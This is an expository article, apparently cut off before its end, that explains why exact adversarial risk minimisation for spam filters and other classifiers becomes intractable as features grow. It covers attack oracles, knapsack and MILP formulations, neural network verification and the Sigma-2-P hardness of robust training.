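# Why exact adversarial risk minimisation becomes intractable as the number of features grows

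## What adversarial risk minimisation asks for

Adversarial risk minimisation is a way of training classifiers when people change their behaviour to avoid detection. A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label. The standard example is a spam filter, which labels an email malicious or benign. Ordinary training picks the rule with the lowest error on a collection of past emails. Spammers then rewrite their emails to get past the filter, so its error on the past emails no longer predicts its performance well. Adversarial risk minimisation instead picks the rule with the lowest error after spammers have rewritten their emails.

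Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave an early account of the problem, as a game between a classifier and a spammer, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Most of what follows uses the version that Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik set out in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) and generalised in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018). In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016), Li, Vorobeychik and Chen reported that the 2014 method did not scale beyond 10 to 30 features and proposed a faster substitute, RAD.

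### Ordinary risk and adversarial risk

A feature is one measured property of an input. In a simple spam filter each feature records whether a particular word occurs in the email: 1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't. An email then becomes a list of $n$ zeros and ones, its feature vector $x$, and there are $2^n$ possible vectors. A linear classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present:

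$$f(x) = w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

If the score is above zero the label is malicious ($y = +1$), and otherwise benign ($y = -1$).

Training needs a measure of how wrong a score is. The hinge loss is $\ell(f(x), y) = \max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. It is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it grows in a straight line as the score moves the wrong way. Any misclassified email has a loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never smaller than the number of mistakes. Ordinary training minimises the regularised empirical risk,

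$$L(w) = \sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \delta \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where the last term, a constant $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights, discourages the learner from leaning on too many words.

To get the adversarial version, Li and Vorobeychik leave the benign emails alone and replace each malicious email $x_i$ by $O(w, x_i)$, the email its sender would write on facing a filter with weights $w$:

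$$L_A(w; O) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} \ell(f(x_i), -1) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \ell(f(O(w, x_i)), +1) + \delta \lVert w \rVert_1$$

This is the adversarial risk, and $O$ is the attack oracle, a procedure that takes a classifier and an input and returns the altered input. The definition does not restrict how $O$ works. It can solve an optimisation problem or imitate people. Li and colleagues also used an oracle fitted to human subjects who had tried to edit emails to get them past a filter.

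Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious email in the training set as the ideal instance of a separate attacker, meaning the message that attacker would send if there were no filter. This assumption is convenient but not obviously true of real spam, since spammers often write with a filter in mind.

### Who moves first

The learner commits to $w$, and the attackers then respond to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled spam filtering this way in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The order suits spam filtering because the filter is already in place when the spammer starts editing, as Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*. The result is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another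 one among its constraints. The inner problem is the attacker's search for the best altered email, and the outer problem is the learner's search for the best weights.

The altered emails $O(w, x_i)$ depend on the weights $w$ that the learner is choosing. Dalvi and colleagues solved an easier problem, in which the spammer attacks a filter trained the ordinary way and the learner then computes the best reply to those attacks. The attacks depend only on the old weights, so they stay fixed while the learner searches for new ones. However, this approach doesn't account for a spammer who then studies the new filter. Minimising adversarial risk does, but each candidate $w$ then has its own set of altered emails.

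How much the attacker knows is a separate modelling choice. In the 2018 model, attackers know everything about the classifier, including its scores. In the 2014 model, they can only send test emails, up to a fixed number, and see which get through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already objected that perfect knowledge is unrealistic, but assuming it is the cautious choice for a defender.

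### What the attacker wants

Two kinds of attacker recur in this literature, and they lead to different optimisation problems.

The first has costs and aims of its own. Lowd and Meek measure the cost of an altered email by how far it departs from the ideal one,

$$c(x', x) = \sum_j a_j \lvert x'_j - x_j \rvert$$

where $a_j$ is the price of changing feature $j$. Deleting the name of the product on sale would cost a spammer more than deleting most other words. The attacker looks for the cheapest $x'$ that the filter labels benign. Li and Vorobeychik added a budget $B$ in 2014: if even the cheapest successful evasion costs more than $B$, the attacker gives up and sends the ideal email unchanged. They also argued that adding up word changes overstates the cost of evasion when "cash" can stand in for "money", and proposed a cost function that allows for such swaps.

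The other is the worst-case attacker, who picks the permitted alteration that harms the learner most. The learner then minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises. This is a common way to set up the problem for neural networks. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022), for instance, has the classifier choose first and then lets the adversary move each input by at most a fixed radius.

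Assuming a worst-case attacker is safe because the loss it causes is an upper limit on what any attacker with the same permitted alterations can cause, whatever their motives. The objection is that real attackers mostly aren't trying to hurt the learner. In an example from Brückner and Scheffer, repeated by Benfield and colleagues, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which isn't simply the opposite of what an email filter's operator wants. Li and Vorobeychik call the worst-case model overly conservative, especially with losses like the hinge loss. Even the cost-minimising attacker may be more capable than real ones. Li and colleagues compared their automated attacks with people's attempts on 10 spam and phishing emails, a small sample, and found that the people were much less effective.

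### Three words, eight emails

A filter with three features can be worked through by hand. Its features are the words "free", "prize" and "meeting", with weights $w = (2, 1, -2)$. The training set has two spam emails, one containing "free" and "prize" and the other only "free". It also has two benign emails, one containing only "meeting" and the other "prize" and "meeting". Adding or deleting a word costs 1, and $\delta = 0$, which drops the regularisation term.

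| Words present | $x$ | Score | Label | Hinge loss if it is spam | In the training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 000 | 0 | benign | 1 | |
| meeting | 001 | −2 | benign | 3 | benign |
| prize | 010 | 1 | malicious | 0 | |
| prize, meeting | 011 | −1 | benign | 2 | benign |
| free | 100 | 2 | malicious | 0 | spam |
| free, meeting | 101 | 0 | benign | 1 | |
| free, prize | 110 | 3 | malicious | 0 | spam |
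| free, prize, meeting | 111 | 1 | malicious | 0 | |

All four training emails are on the correct side by at least 1, so the ordinary risk is 0.

If each cost-minimising attacker now has a budget of 1, the sender of 100 can delete "free" or add "meeting". Either change lowers the score to 0, so the email gets through and the loss is 1. No single change works for the sender of 110 (the three options score 1, 2 and 1), so that sender sends the original and the loss is 0. The adversarial risk is 1.

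With a budget of 2, the sender of 100 still makes one change, because a second would use more of the budget and gain nothing. The sender of 110 can now evade with two changes, to 000, 101 or 011. The first two give a loss of 1 and the third a loss of 2, so the adversarial risk is 2 or 3 depending on how the attacker breaks the tie. Li and Vorobeychik assume that the oracle returns a single answer, though they acknowledge that an optimisation problem may have several. Benfield and colleagues assume that ties go against the learner, which makes the risk here 3.

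A worst-case attacker with the same budget lowers the scores as far as possible. Email 100 becomes 001, with a loss of 3, and 110 becomes 011, with a loss of 2, for a total of 5. Two spam emails get through in each of these budget-2 cases, so the gap between 3 and 5 comes entirely from the hinge loss increasing with how far past the boundary an email lands. This is the excessive caution that Li and Vorobeychik criticise.

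So far $w$ has been fixed, but minimisation means trying other weights. The filter with $w = (2, 0, -1)$, for example, ignores "prize", and its ordinary risk is also 0.

| Attacker | Risk with $w = (2, 1, -2)$ | Risk with $w = (2, 0, -1)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| cost-minimising, budget 1 | 1 | 2 |
| cost-minimising, budget 2, ties against the learner | 3 | 2 |
| worst-case, budget 2 | 5 | 4 |

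Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either filter. Adversarial risk does, and which one it favours depends on the attacker's budget.

For the cost-minimising attacker it is even possible to show that these two filters are the best available. An email with none of the three words scores 0 whatever the weights are, so it always gets through. With a budget of 2, both spammers can afford to delete everything, which means both get through against any $w$, and two evasions cost at least 2 in hinge loss. The filter $(2, 0, -1)$ achieves exactly 2, so no linear filter of this form can beat it. With a budget of 1, only the sender of 100 is sure of an exit, no filter can go below 1, and $(2, 1, -2)$ achieves 1. (The guaranteed exit is a quirk of scoring with no threshold. Lowd and Meek compare the score with an adjustable threshold $T$ instead of zero, which can close it.)

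### Three things "exact" can mean

An exact attack is an optimal solution of the inner problem, meaning that no permitted alteration is better for the attacker against a given fixed classifier. One can find exact attacks by inspecting the table of eight emails.

Training is exact if it solves the outer problem, so that no other classifier in the permitted family has a lower adversarial risk on the training data. Showing this requires both finding a good classifier and proving a lower bound that rules out anything better. In the example, that bound came from a lucky observation about the empty email. Many methods don't guarantee an exact solution. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, note that their bilevel problem is non-convex, meaning that it can have valleys that are not the lowest one. They add that algorithms for such problems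 usually find only stationary points, where no small adjustment gives a first-order improvement. Authors are not always consistent about whether they claim a local or a global optimum. Li and Vorobeychik wrote in 2014 that their iterative procedure converges on a "locally optimal" solution, while the 2018 paper describes essentially the same procedure as converging on an optimal one.

The qualifier "in the permitted family" also matters. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a small example with two classifiers that each err a quarter of the time on untouched data and every time under a worst-case attack. Choosing between them by a coin flip that the attacker can't foresee lowers the error under attack to three quarters. An exact search over single fixed classifiers would not find this randomised classifier.

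The last meaning is the lowest possible risk on future emails, which is what the operator of a filter cares about. Adversarial risk on the training data is a proxy for this, as Li and Vorobeychik say, and a classifier that minimises it exactly can still do badly on future emails if the training set is small or the model of the attacker is wrong. Most of what follows concerns exact attacks and exact training, because these become intractable as $n$ grows.

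### Integer programs and hardness

Li and Vorobeychik formulate exact training as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. This form suits yes-or-no choices. Dalvi and colleagues had already written the spammer's problem as an integer program in which each variable is 1 if the spammer makes a certain change and 0 if not.

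In the three-word example, the sender of 110 facing $w = (2, 1, -2)$ must bring a score of 3 down to 0. Deleting "free" lowers the score by 2, deleting "prize" by 1, and adding "meeting" by 2. With variables $d_1, d_2, d_3$ for the three changes, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } d_1 + d_2 + d_3 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2d_1 + d_2 + 2d_3 \ge 3, \quad d_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

The usual way to solve a MILP exactly is branch-and-bound. The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a much easier ordinary linear program. Here the fractional optimum is 1.5, which means deleting "free" and adding half of "meeting". No whole-number solution can have a lower objective value, and since those values are whole numbers, the minimum is at least 2. Making both changes in full gives 2, so that solution is optimal and the search ends. If the bound doesn't prove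 the best known solution optimal, the solver picks a variable, splits the problem into one copy where it is 0 and another where it is 1, and repeats. It can discard a whole branch as soon as the branch's bound is no better than a solution already found. If it runs out of time, it can still report the best solution so far and its distance from the bound.

The solver's running time depends mainly on how many branches it can discard. If it discards almost none, the work can double with every additional yes-or-no variable, so the worst-case running time is exponential. Ten binary features allow 1,024 different emails, 30 allow about a billion, and the 2,000 that Li and colleagues used in their Enron email experiments allow a number with 603 digits. In practice, solvers often discard most of the tree, and how much they discard varies a lot with how the problem is formulated.

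NP-hardness is a formal notion of intractability. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. No algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

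A hardness proof concerns solving all instances of a problem. It shows that difficult instances exist as problems get larger, but not that the instances arising from real email are among them, and it doesn't give a number of features at which exact solution becomes impractical. For example, Dalvi and colleagues proved their spammer's problem NP-hard, but they also gave an algorithm that solves it to any desired precision by rounding the weights. For a given rounding, its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

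## How hard it is to compute the optimal attack

Once the filter's weights are fixed, the inner problem is to find the smallest change to a given malicious email that gets it past the filter. The difficulty depends heavily on the type of classifier. Sorting a list may be enough to solve the problem for a linear filter, but for some small neural networks a solver can run for half an hour without finishing.

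### Linear classifiers with equal costs

In a linear classifier each change has a fixed effect on the score, whatever else the attacker changes. Deleting word $j$ lowers the score by $w_j$, and adding it lowers the score by $-w_j$. Call this reduction the gain of the change:

$$g_j = w_j \text{ if } x_j = 1, \qquad g_j = -w_j \text{ if } x_j = 0$$

An email with a positive score $s$ gets through once the gains from the changes add up to at least $s$. Changes with a zero or negative gain are never worth making.

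If every change costs 1, the attacker wants as few changes as possible, so it sorts the changes by gain and makes them in descending order until the total gain reaches $s$. No set of $k$ changes has a larger total gain than the $k$ largest, so if those fall short, every other set of $k$ does too. A worst-case attacker with a budget of $B$ makes the $B$ changes with the largest positive gains. Sorting takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, which take a fraction of a second for tens of thousands of features.

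In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues used this greedy rule for a spammer who can only add words, and it took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average. Lowd and Meek trained linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 binary features, and let the attacker change any of up to 23,000 English words. They used the same rule to find the smallest number of word changes that would disguise a message, so that they could evaluate a different attack against it. Exact attacks on linear filters with thousands of binary features were therefore routine twenty years ago, at least when every change counted equally.

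Continuous features are easy even when costs differ. Lowd and Meek point out that the attacker then needs to alter only one feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because moving any other feature buys less for the same money. For a worst-case attacker who can add any vector $\delta$ of length at most $r$ to the input, Kurtz (2022), in *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming*, uses a standard formula for the lowest score within reach:

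$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x - r \lVert w \rVert^*$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert^*$ is the dual norm, which depends on how one measures the length of $\delta$. If the limit $r$ applies to each feature separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If it applies to the total change, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. Neither case requires a search. The formula no longer applies with binary features, because the attacker can't partly delete a word.

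### Unequal costs and the knapsack problem

When changes to binary features have different prices $a_j$, the attacker has to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_j a_j d_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j g_j d_j \ge s, \quad d_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

This is the minimum-knapsack problem. In the ordinary knapsack problem, a hiker packs the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Here the attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that reaches a required total gain. (A worst-case attacker with a budget faces the ordinary version, since the aim is then the largest gain the budget can buy.)

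A sorted list no longer solves the problem. Take an email with a score of 10 and four useful changes:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delete "free" | 7 | 5 | 1.40 |
| delete "prize" | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| delete "winner" | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| add "meeting" | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The natural greedy rule is to start with the change that lowers the score most per unit of cost. An attacker following it deletes "free", which brings the score down to 3, and then "prize", which takes it below zero, at a total cost of 9. Sorting by gain alone leads to the same choice. But deleting "prize" and "winner" lowers the score by exactly 10 and costs only 8. No lower-cost set works, because a single change is never enough, the only lower-cost pairs have a gain of 7, and any three changes cost at least 11.

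An error of 1 in the attack cost can change the adversarial risk. Suppose the spammer's budget is 8. A greedy attack oracle finds no attack within the budget, so the modelled spammer sends the original email and the hinge loss is 0. An exact oracle finds an attack that lowers the score to 0 and raises the loss to 1. A learner who trains against the greedy oracle would wrongly count this email as safe.

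### Why knapsack hardness is mild

Dalvi and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness rests on the fact that any knapsack problem can take the form of a spammer's problem. In practice, though, knapsack is one of the easiest NP-hard problems, and the reason is dynamic programming, which builds the answer from a table of smaller problems. Suppose the gains and the score are whole numbers. Let $C_j(r)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least $r$ using only the first $j$ changes. The attacker either skips change $j$ or makes it, so

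$$C_j(r) = \min\big(C_{j-1}(r),\; a_j + C_{j-1}(\max(0, r - g_j))\big)$$

with $C_j(0) = 0$, and $C_0(r) = \infty$ for any $r$ above zero.

In the example, reducing the score by 10 with the first two changes takes both of them, so $C_2(10) = 9$, which is the greedy answer. Reducing it by 5 takes only deleting "prize", so $C_2(5) = 4$. Therefore $C_3(10) = \min(9,\, 4 + 4) = 8$. Adding "meeting" doesn't improve on this, so the optimum is $C_4(10) = 8$.

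The table has about $n \times s$ entries. In the example it has 40, more than the 16 possible sets of changes, so the method saves nothing at this size. With 30 features and a score of 1,000, the table has 30,000 entries, compared with about a billion sets. With 2,000 features and a score of 10,000, it has 20 million entries, which is still small for a computer.

This is consistent with NP-hardness because the running time grows with the score $s$ itself, while the length of the input grows only with the number of digits in $s$. If the weights needed 30 digits each, the table could have $10^{30}$ columns. The hard instances of knapsack need such large numbers, but spam filtering doesn't seem to.

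The weights of a real filter are rarely whole numbers, so Dalvi and colleagues' algorithm rounds them. Rounding every gain down and the score up guarantees that any attack in the table works on the real filter, though it may cost slightly more than the true optimum. When the costs are whole numbers, one can avoid rounding the weights by indexing the table by cost and recording the largest gain achievable at each cost.

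Dalvi and colleagues also skip emails that cannot evade the filter. If the best gain per unit of cost, multiplied by the budget, is less than the score, there is no need to fill in a table. They tested unequal costs by making the cost of each added word proportional to its length, with a budget worth 200 characters. Computing the attack took around half a second per email on average, about a hundred times longer than with equal costs but still tractable.

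Knapsack also has approximation algorithms that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, find an attack costing at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the minimum, in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. As the four-word example illustrates, this doesn't guarantee an equally good approximation of the adversarial risk, because if an email's minimum-cost evasion lies right at the budget, a small error can put the attack over it. The error should be harmless for most other emails.

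All of this assumes that the total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its individual feature changes, so neither the sorted list nor the table applies directly to Li and Vorobeychik's cost function for swaps such as "cash" for "money".

### Attacking a filter without knowing its weights

Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who, unlike the one considered so far, doesn't know the filter's weights. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send any number of test messages, but sees only whether each gets past. They asked whether the attacker can find a way past the filter that requires only small changes to the intended message, using a number of test messages that is polynomial in $n$ and in the length of the filter's description.

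For linear filters with binary features and equal costs, they proved that the attacker can always get within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost. The proof doesn't cover unequal costs. The algorithm starts from the message that got through and lists its differences from the ideal spam email. It then repeatedly tries two kinds of edit, keeping an edit only if the message still gets through:

- undo a single difference
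- undo two differences and introduce one new difference in their place.

Each successful edit lowers the cost by 1, and the algorithm stops when none succeeds.

To see why the result is within a factor of 2, suppose the cheapest evasion needs $m$ changes and the algorithm has stopped at a message with more than $2m$. Between them, the $m$ optimal changes achieve the required reduction in score, so the best of them contributes at least $1/m$ of it. The current message has enough changes for $m$ pairs, with at least one change left over. If every pair contributed at least $1/m$ of the required reduction, the pairs would be sufficient by themselves, and the algorithm would already have undone the leftover change. So some pair contributes less than $1/m$, and swapping it for the best optimal change keeps the message below the threshold. The algorithm would have made that swap instead of stopping.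 (The full proof also deals with changes that both messages share.)

On the Hotmail filters, the results were much better than the guarantee. The median attack cost was 10% to 17% above the minimum, depending on the filter and the word list, and the highest was 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no word that affected the label, which made up 16% of runs with one type of filter and 28% with the other. The attacker needed many test messages, with a median of 261,000 for a naive Bayes filter with the full word list, though about 23,000 to 25,000 were enough with lists of 1,000 words.

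Lowd and Meek also proved that, for linear filters with binary features, it is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) to decide whether a given feature ever matters, that is, whether two emails differing only in that feature can get different labels. This result concerns fully reconstructing the filter, which the attacker doesn't need to do. The factor-2 algorithm works with only partial knowledge of the weights.

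For arbitrary classifiers, there is no shortcut to finding the optimal attack. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that lets through exactly two emails. An attacker who knows the one that suits their purpose less well can find the other only by luck or by trying a number of messages that is exponential in the number of features.

### Tree ensembles

The sorted list and the knapsack table both depend on each change having a fixed gain, which is no longer true once a classifier combines several simpler ones. Kurtz formulates the exact attack as an integer program even for a majority vote of linear classifiers, because the attacker has to choose which classifiers to fool.

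Tree ensembles are a popular classifier of this combined type. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and outputs a number that depends on the results, and the ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Flipping one feature can change which tests a tree applies next, so the effect of the flip depends on the other features.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves that finding any input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, even with no limit on how much the attacker changes the input. This step is trivial for a linear filter, because including the words with negative weights and leaving out the rest gives the lowest possible score.

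The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ is true, or $x_1$ is false, or $x_2$ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Each clause becomes a small tree that checks its three variables one after another. With $T$ clauses, each tree outputs 1 when its clause holds and $-T$ when it doesn't. The outputs sum to $T$ if every clause holds, and to at most $(T - 1) - T = -1$ if any clause fails. Finding an input with a positive sum is therefore the same as finding an assignment that satisfies every clause.

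Trees trained on real data aren't built to encode logic puzzles, and the paper acknowledges that they may be easy to attack in practice. It also gives an algorithm for optimal evasion, which expresses the tree ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The program has a yes-or-no variable for each distinct question in the trees, and linear constraints link the answers to the trees' outputs. With $n$ binary features there are only $n$ distinct questions, however many trees there are, so a large ensemble on 30 binary features needs only 30 of these variables.

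### Neural networks

A neural network passes the input through layers of units. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of the previous layer's outputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is linear on either side of a kink at $z = 0$. If the attacker knew which side of zero each unit's $z$ would fall on, the network would be linear and the attacker could find the optimal attack by solving a linear program.

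In Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, the attack on general ReLU classifiers is NP-complete, again by a reduction from 3-SAT. The practical cost depends on how many units could be on either side of zero. Suppose that, over all the alterations open to the attacker, a unit's sum always lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the unit always passes its sum on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$ its output is always 0. Neither case involves a choice. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the unit is undecided, and the MILP needs a variable $a \in \{0,1\}$ with the constraints

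$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u a, \quad y \le z - l(1 - a)$$

where $y$ is the unit's output. Setting $a = 0$ forces $y$ to be 0, and setting $a = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. With $k$ undecided units there are up to $2^k$ combinations for the solver to rule out.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applies this formulation to MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each image, the solver either finds a successful attack or produces a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to the image changes the label. Some of the networks were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, and others were trained on examples from a gradient-based attack.

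| Network and training | Units | Undecided units (average) | Wrong labels ruled out in advance (average, of 9) | Mean time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| small convolutional, upper bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| small convolutional, gradient attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| large convolutional, upper bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| two layers of 200, gradient attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
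| one layer of 500, another upper bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

All five networks take the same 784 pixels as input, yet the mean time varies by a factor of almost 90. The total number of units doesn't explain this either. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the one with 546 undecided units takes about 39 times as long as the one with 121. The slowest network is one of the smallest and has fewer undecided units than the large convolutional one, but the solver couldn't rule out any of the nine wrong labels in advance, so it had more cases to check. For about 16% of the images, the solver still had no answer for this network at the 20-minute time limit.

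Computation time depends as much on the formulation as on the network. Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds $l$ and $u$ separately for each unit. When they instead used a looser symmetric bound, as some earlier verifiers had, the mean time to answer the same question for the first network in the table rose from 3.5 seconds to over an hour and a quarter.

The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified small colour photographs. The solver timed out on only 0.31% of the photographs, but the network had been trained in a way that made it easy to verify, and it mislabelled 73% of them before any attack.

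These figures are historical. Tools of this kind now compete against each other, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describes the latest round. To compare speed and scalability, the organisers run every tool on the same type of hardware, with standard file formats for the networks and the properties to prove. Tjeng and colleagues could not make such a comparison because none of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so they estimated the difference by switching off parts of their own verifier.

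Pixels are continuous, so the inputs added no yes-or-no variables of their own in these experiments. Binary features would add one each.

Binarised networks are harder for a MILP solver. Their weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, and each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its sum. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, gave every hidden unit a yes-or-no variable and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.01. For a network with two layers of 100 units, the solver found optimal attacks in 27 seconds on average. With two layers of 200 the average was 777 seconds, so doubling the number of variables multiplied the time by 29. As the permitted change grew, most runs hit the time limit. (The paper gives this limit as 3 minutes in one place and 1,800 seconds in another. An average of 777 seconds only makes sense with the longer one.)

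Khalil and colleagues attributed the slowdown largely to the weak bounds the solver gets by allowing fractional values, which prevent it from discarding many branches. They concluded that their exact attack was too slow to use inside training, which requires running it repeatedly. Their alternative solves a small integer program for each layer in turn. It doesn't guarantee an optimal attack, but it found nearly as many successful attacks as the exact method on the small networks.

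### How close heuristic attacks come to exact ones

If approximate attacks are almost always as good as exact ones, the hardness of the inner problem matters less. Marro and Lombardi measured the gap on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, a dataset of colour photographs. They trained nine small networks per dataset and ran seven heuristics on every image, one of which only added random noise. They compared the nearest successful attack found by any of the seven with the nearest one that exists, as computed by the MILP solver of Tjeng and colleagues. The resulting collection of attacks is called UG100.

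The heuristic attacks found adversarial examples that were on average 4.1% further from the original image than necessary on MNIST and 2.2% further on CIFAR10. The error was very predictable, so scaling the heuristic distance gives a good estimate of the true distance. A lighter configuration of the same heuristics did about equally well and took around 8 hours on one desktop computer. The full experiment, including the exact attacks and test runs, used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

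Marro and Lombardi's numbers call for some caution because they exclude the cases in which the solver failed to prove optimality, which were 12% of the total on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR10. Those are the hardest cases for the exact method, and the heuristics may be worse on them too. The networks were also small, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, because the exact attack wasn't feasible on much larger ones.

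The error in the adversarial risk can also be larger than a small average error in distance suggests, for the same reason as in the four-word example. Tjeng and colleagues found that a strong gradient attack was most likely to miss when the nearest successful alteration was close to the permitted limit. On one MNIST network with a limit of 0.1, the gradient attack succeeded on 4.11% of the images and the exact attack on 4.38%. On a network of the same design, trained and tested with a limit of 0.4, the figures were 39% and 49%. A pool of seven heuristic attacks would presumably have missed fewer images than this single one.

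### Attacks with 30 binary features

These difficulties are minor for a linear filter with 30 binary features. The optimal attack can be found by sorting 30 numbers if the costs are equal, or by filling in a knapsack table with perhaps 30,000 entries if they are not.

An attacker with no clever algorithm could still try all of the billion or so possible emails. If each email differs from the last by one word, updating the score takes one addition, and an ordinary computer finishes in seconds. Trying every email also works when costs aren't additive, as with "cash" and "money". With a tree ensemble or a small neural network, each email takes longer to score, but the number of emails is the same.

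The reported limit of 10 to 30 features must therefore come mainly from the outer problem. The learner needs the optimal attack on every malicious email in the training set, for weights that are still undecided. The gains $g_j$ are then unknown, so they cannot be sorted or entered in the table.

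## Why training against optimal attacks is harder than attacking

An attacker facing a fixed filter needs one altered email that gets through. A learner who wants a robust filter needs weights that let no altered email through. If $A(x)$ is the set of alterations that the sender of a spam email $x$ can afford, the two questions are

$$\text{attack:}\quad \exists\, x' \in A(x):\; f_w(x') \le 0$$

$$\text{robust training:}\quad \exists\, w\;\; \forall\, x' \in A(x):\; f_w(x') > 0$$

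where $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". An attacker can prove that the answer is yes by producing the altered email, which anyone can check by computing its score. A learner can produce the weights, but checking them means ruling out every affordable alteration, and there may be exponentially many.

### The class above NP

The class $\Sigma_2^P$ ("sigma two P") consists of yes-or-no questions of the second form: is there a $u$ such that, for every $v$, some condition holds? Both $u$ and $v$ must have polynomial length, and a computer must be able to check the condition in polynomial time. NP is the special case with no $v$.

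A small example is the Subset-Sum-Interval problem, which *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) uses in a hardness proof. The task is to decide whether an interval contains a whole number that no subset of a given list of whole numbers adds up to. For the list 1, 3 and 6 and the interval from 4 to 5, 5 is such a number. Proposing 5 is easy, but confirming it means ruling out all eight subsets, and each number added to the list doubles the subsets to rule out.

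An NP solver can rule out the subsets, and robust training has the same structure. A search over weights would need an NP solver to decide, for each candidate, whether an attack exists. Even if that solver answered instantly, the search over candidates would remain. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem (one of the hardest in the class), even with such a solver, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is the sequence of classes obtained by alternating more and more quantifiers. Most complexity theorists expect each level to be strictly harder than the last, but nobody has proved it.

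Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes the link between quantifiers and complexity classes precise for networks of piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. One can describe such a network by linear equations and inequalities whose total length is proportional to its size. By a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985, the quantifiers in front of this description then determine the problem's complexity class. One example is the problem of detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes a network misbehave on any input containing it. A network has a backdoor if there is a trigger that works for every input, and Wurm proves that deciding this is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete when the trigger's values come from a finite set.

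Wurm's argument requires the weights to be fixed, so that only the inputs are unknown, but in training the weights are unknown too. If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem's description multiplies unknowns together, and the problem moves to complexity classes defined in terms of real arithmetic. If the weights have a limited number of digits, as they do on a computer, robust training is in $\Sigma_2^P$.

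### Robust training of ReLU networks

Marro and Lombardi (ICML 2023) proved that robust training of ReLU classifiers is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, even with a single training example. Their problem specifies an input, a radius, a network with adjustable parameters, and a rule for which parameter settings are valid. The question is whether some valid setting makes the network give the same label to every input within that radius of the original.

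The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding, for a logical formula $R(p, q)$ in true-or-false variables, whether some choice of $p$ makes $R$ false for every $q$. Marro and Lombardi build a ReLU network whose parameters are $p$ and whose input is $q$. ReLU units can implement "and", "or" and "not", so a network of modest size can compute the formula.

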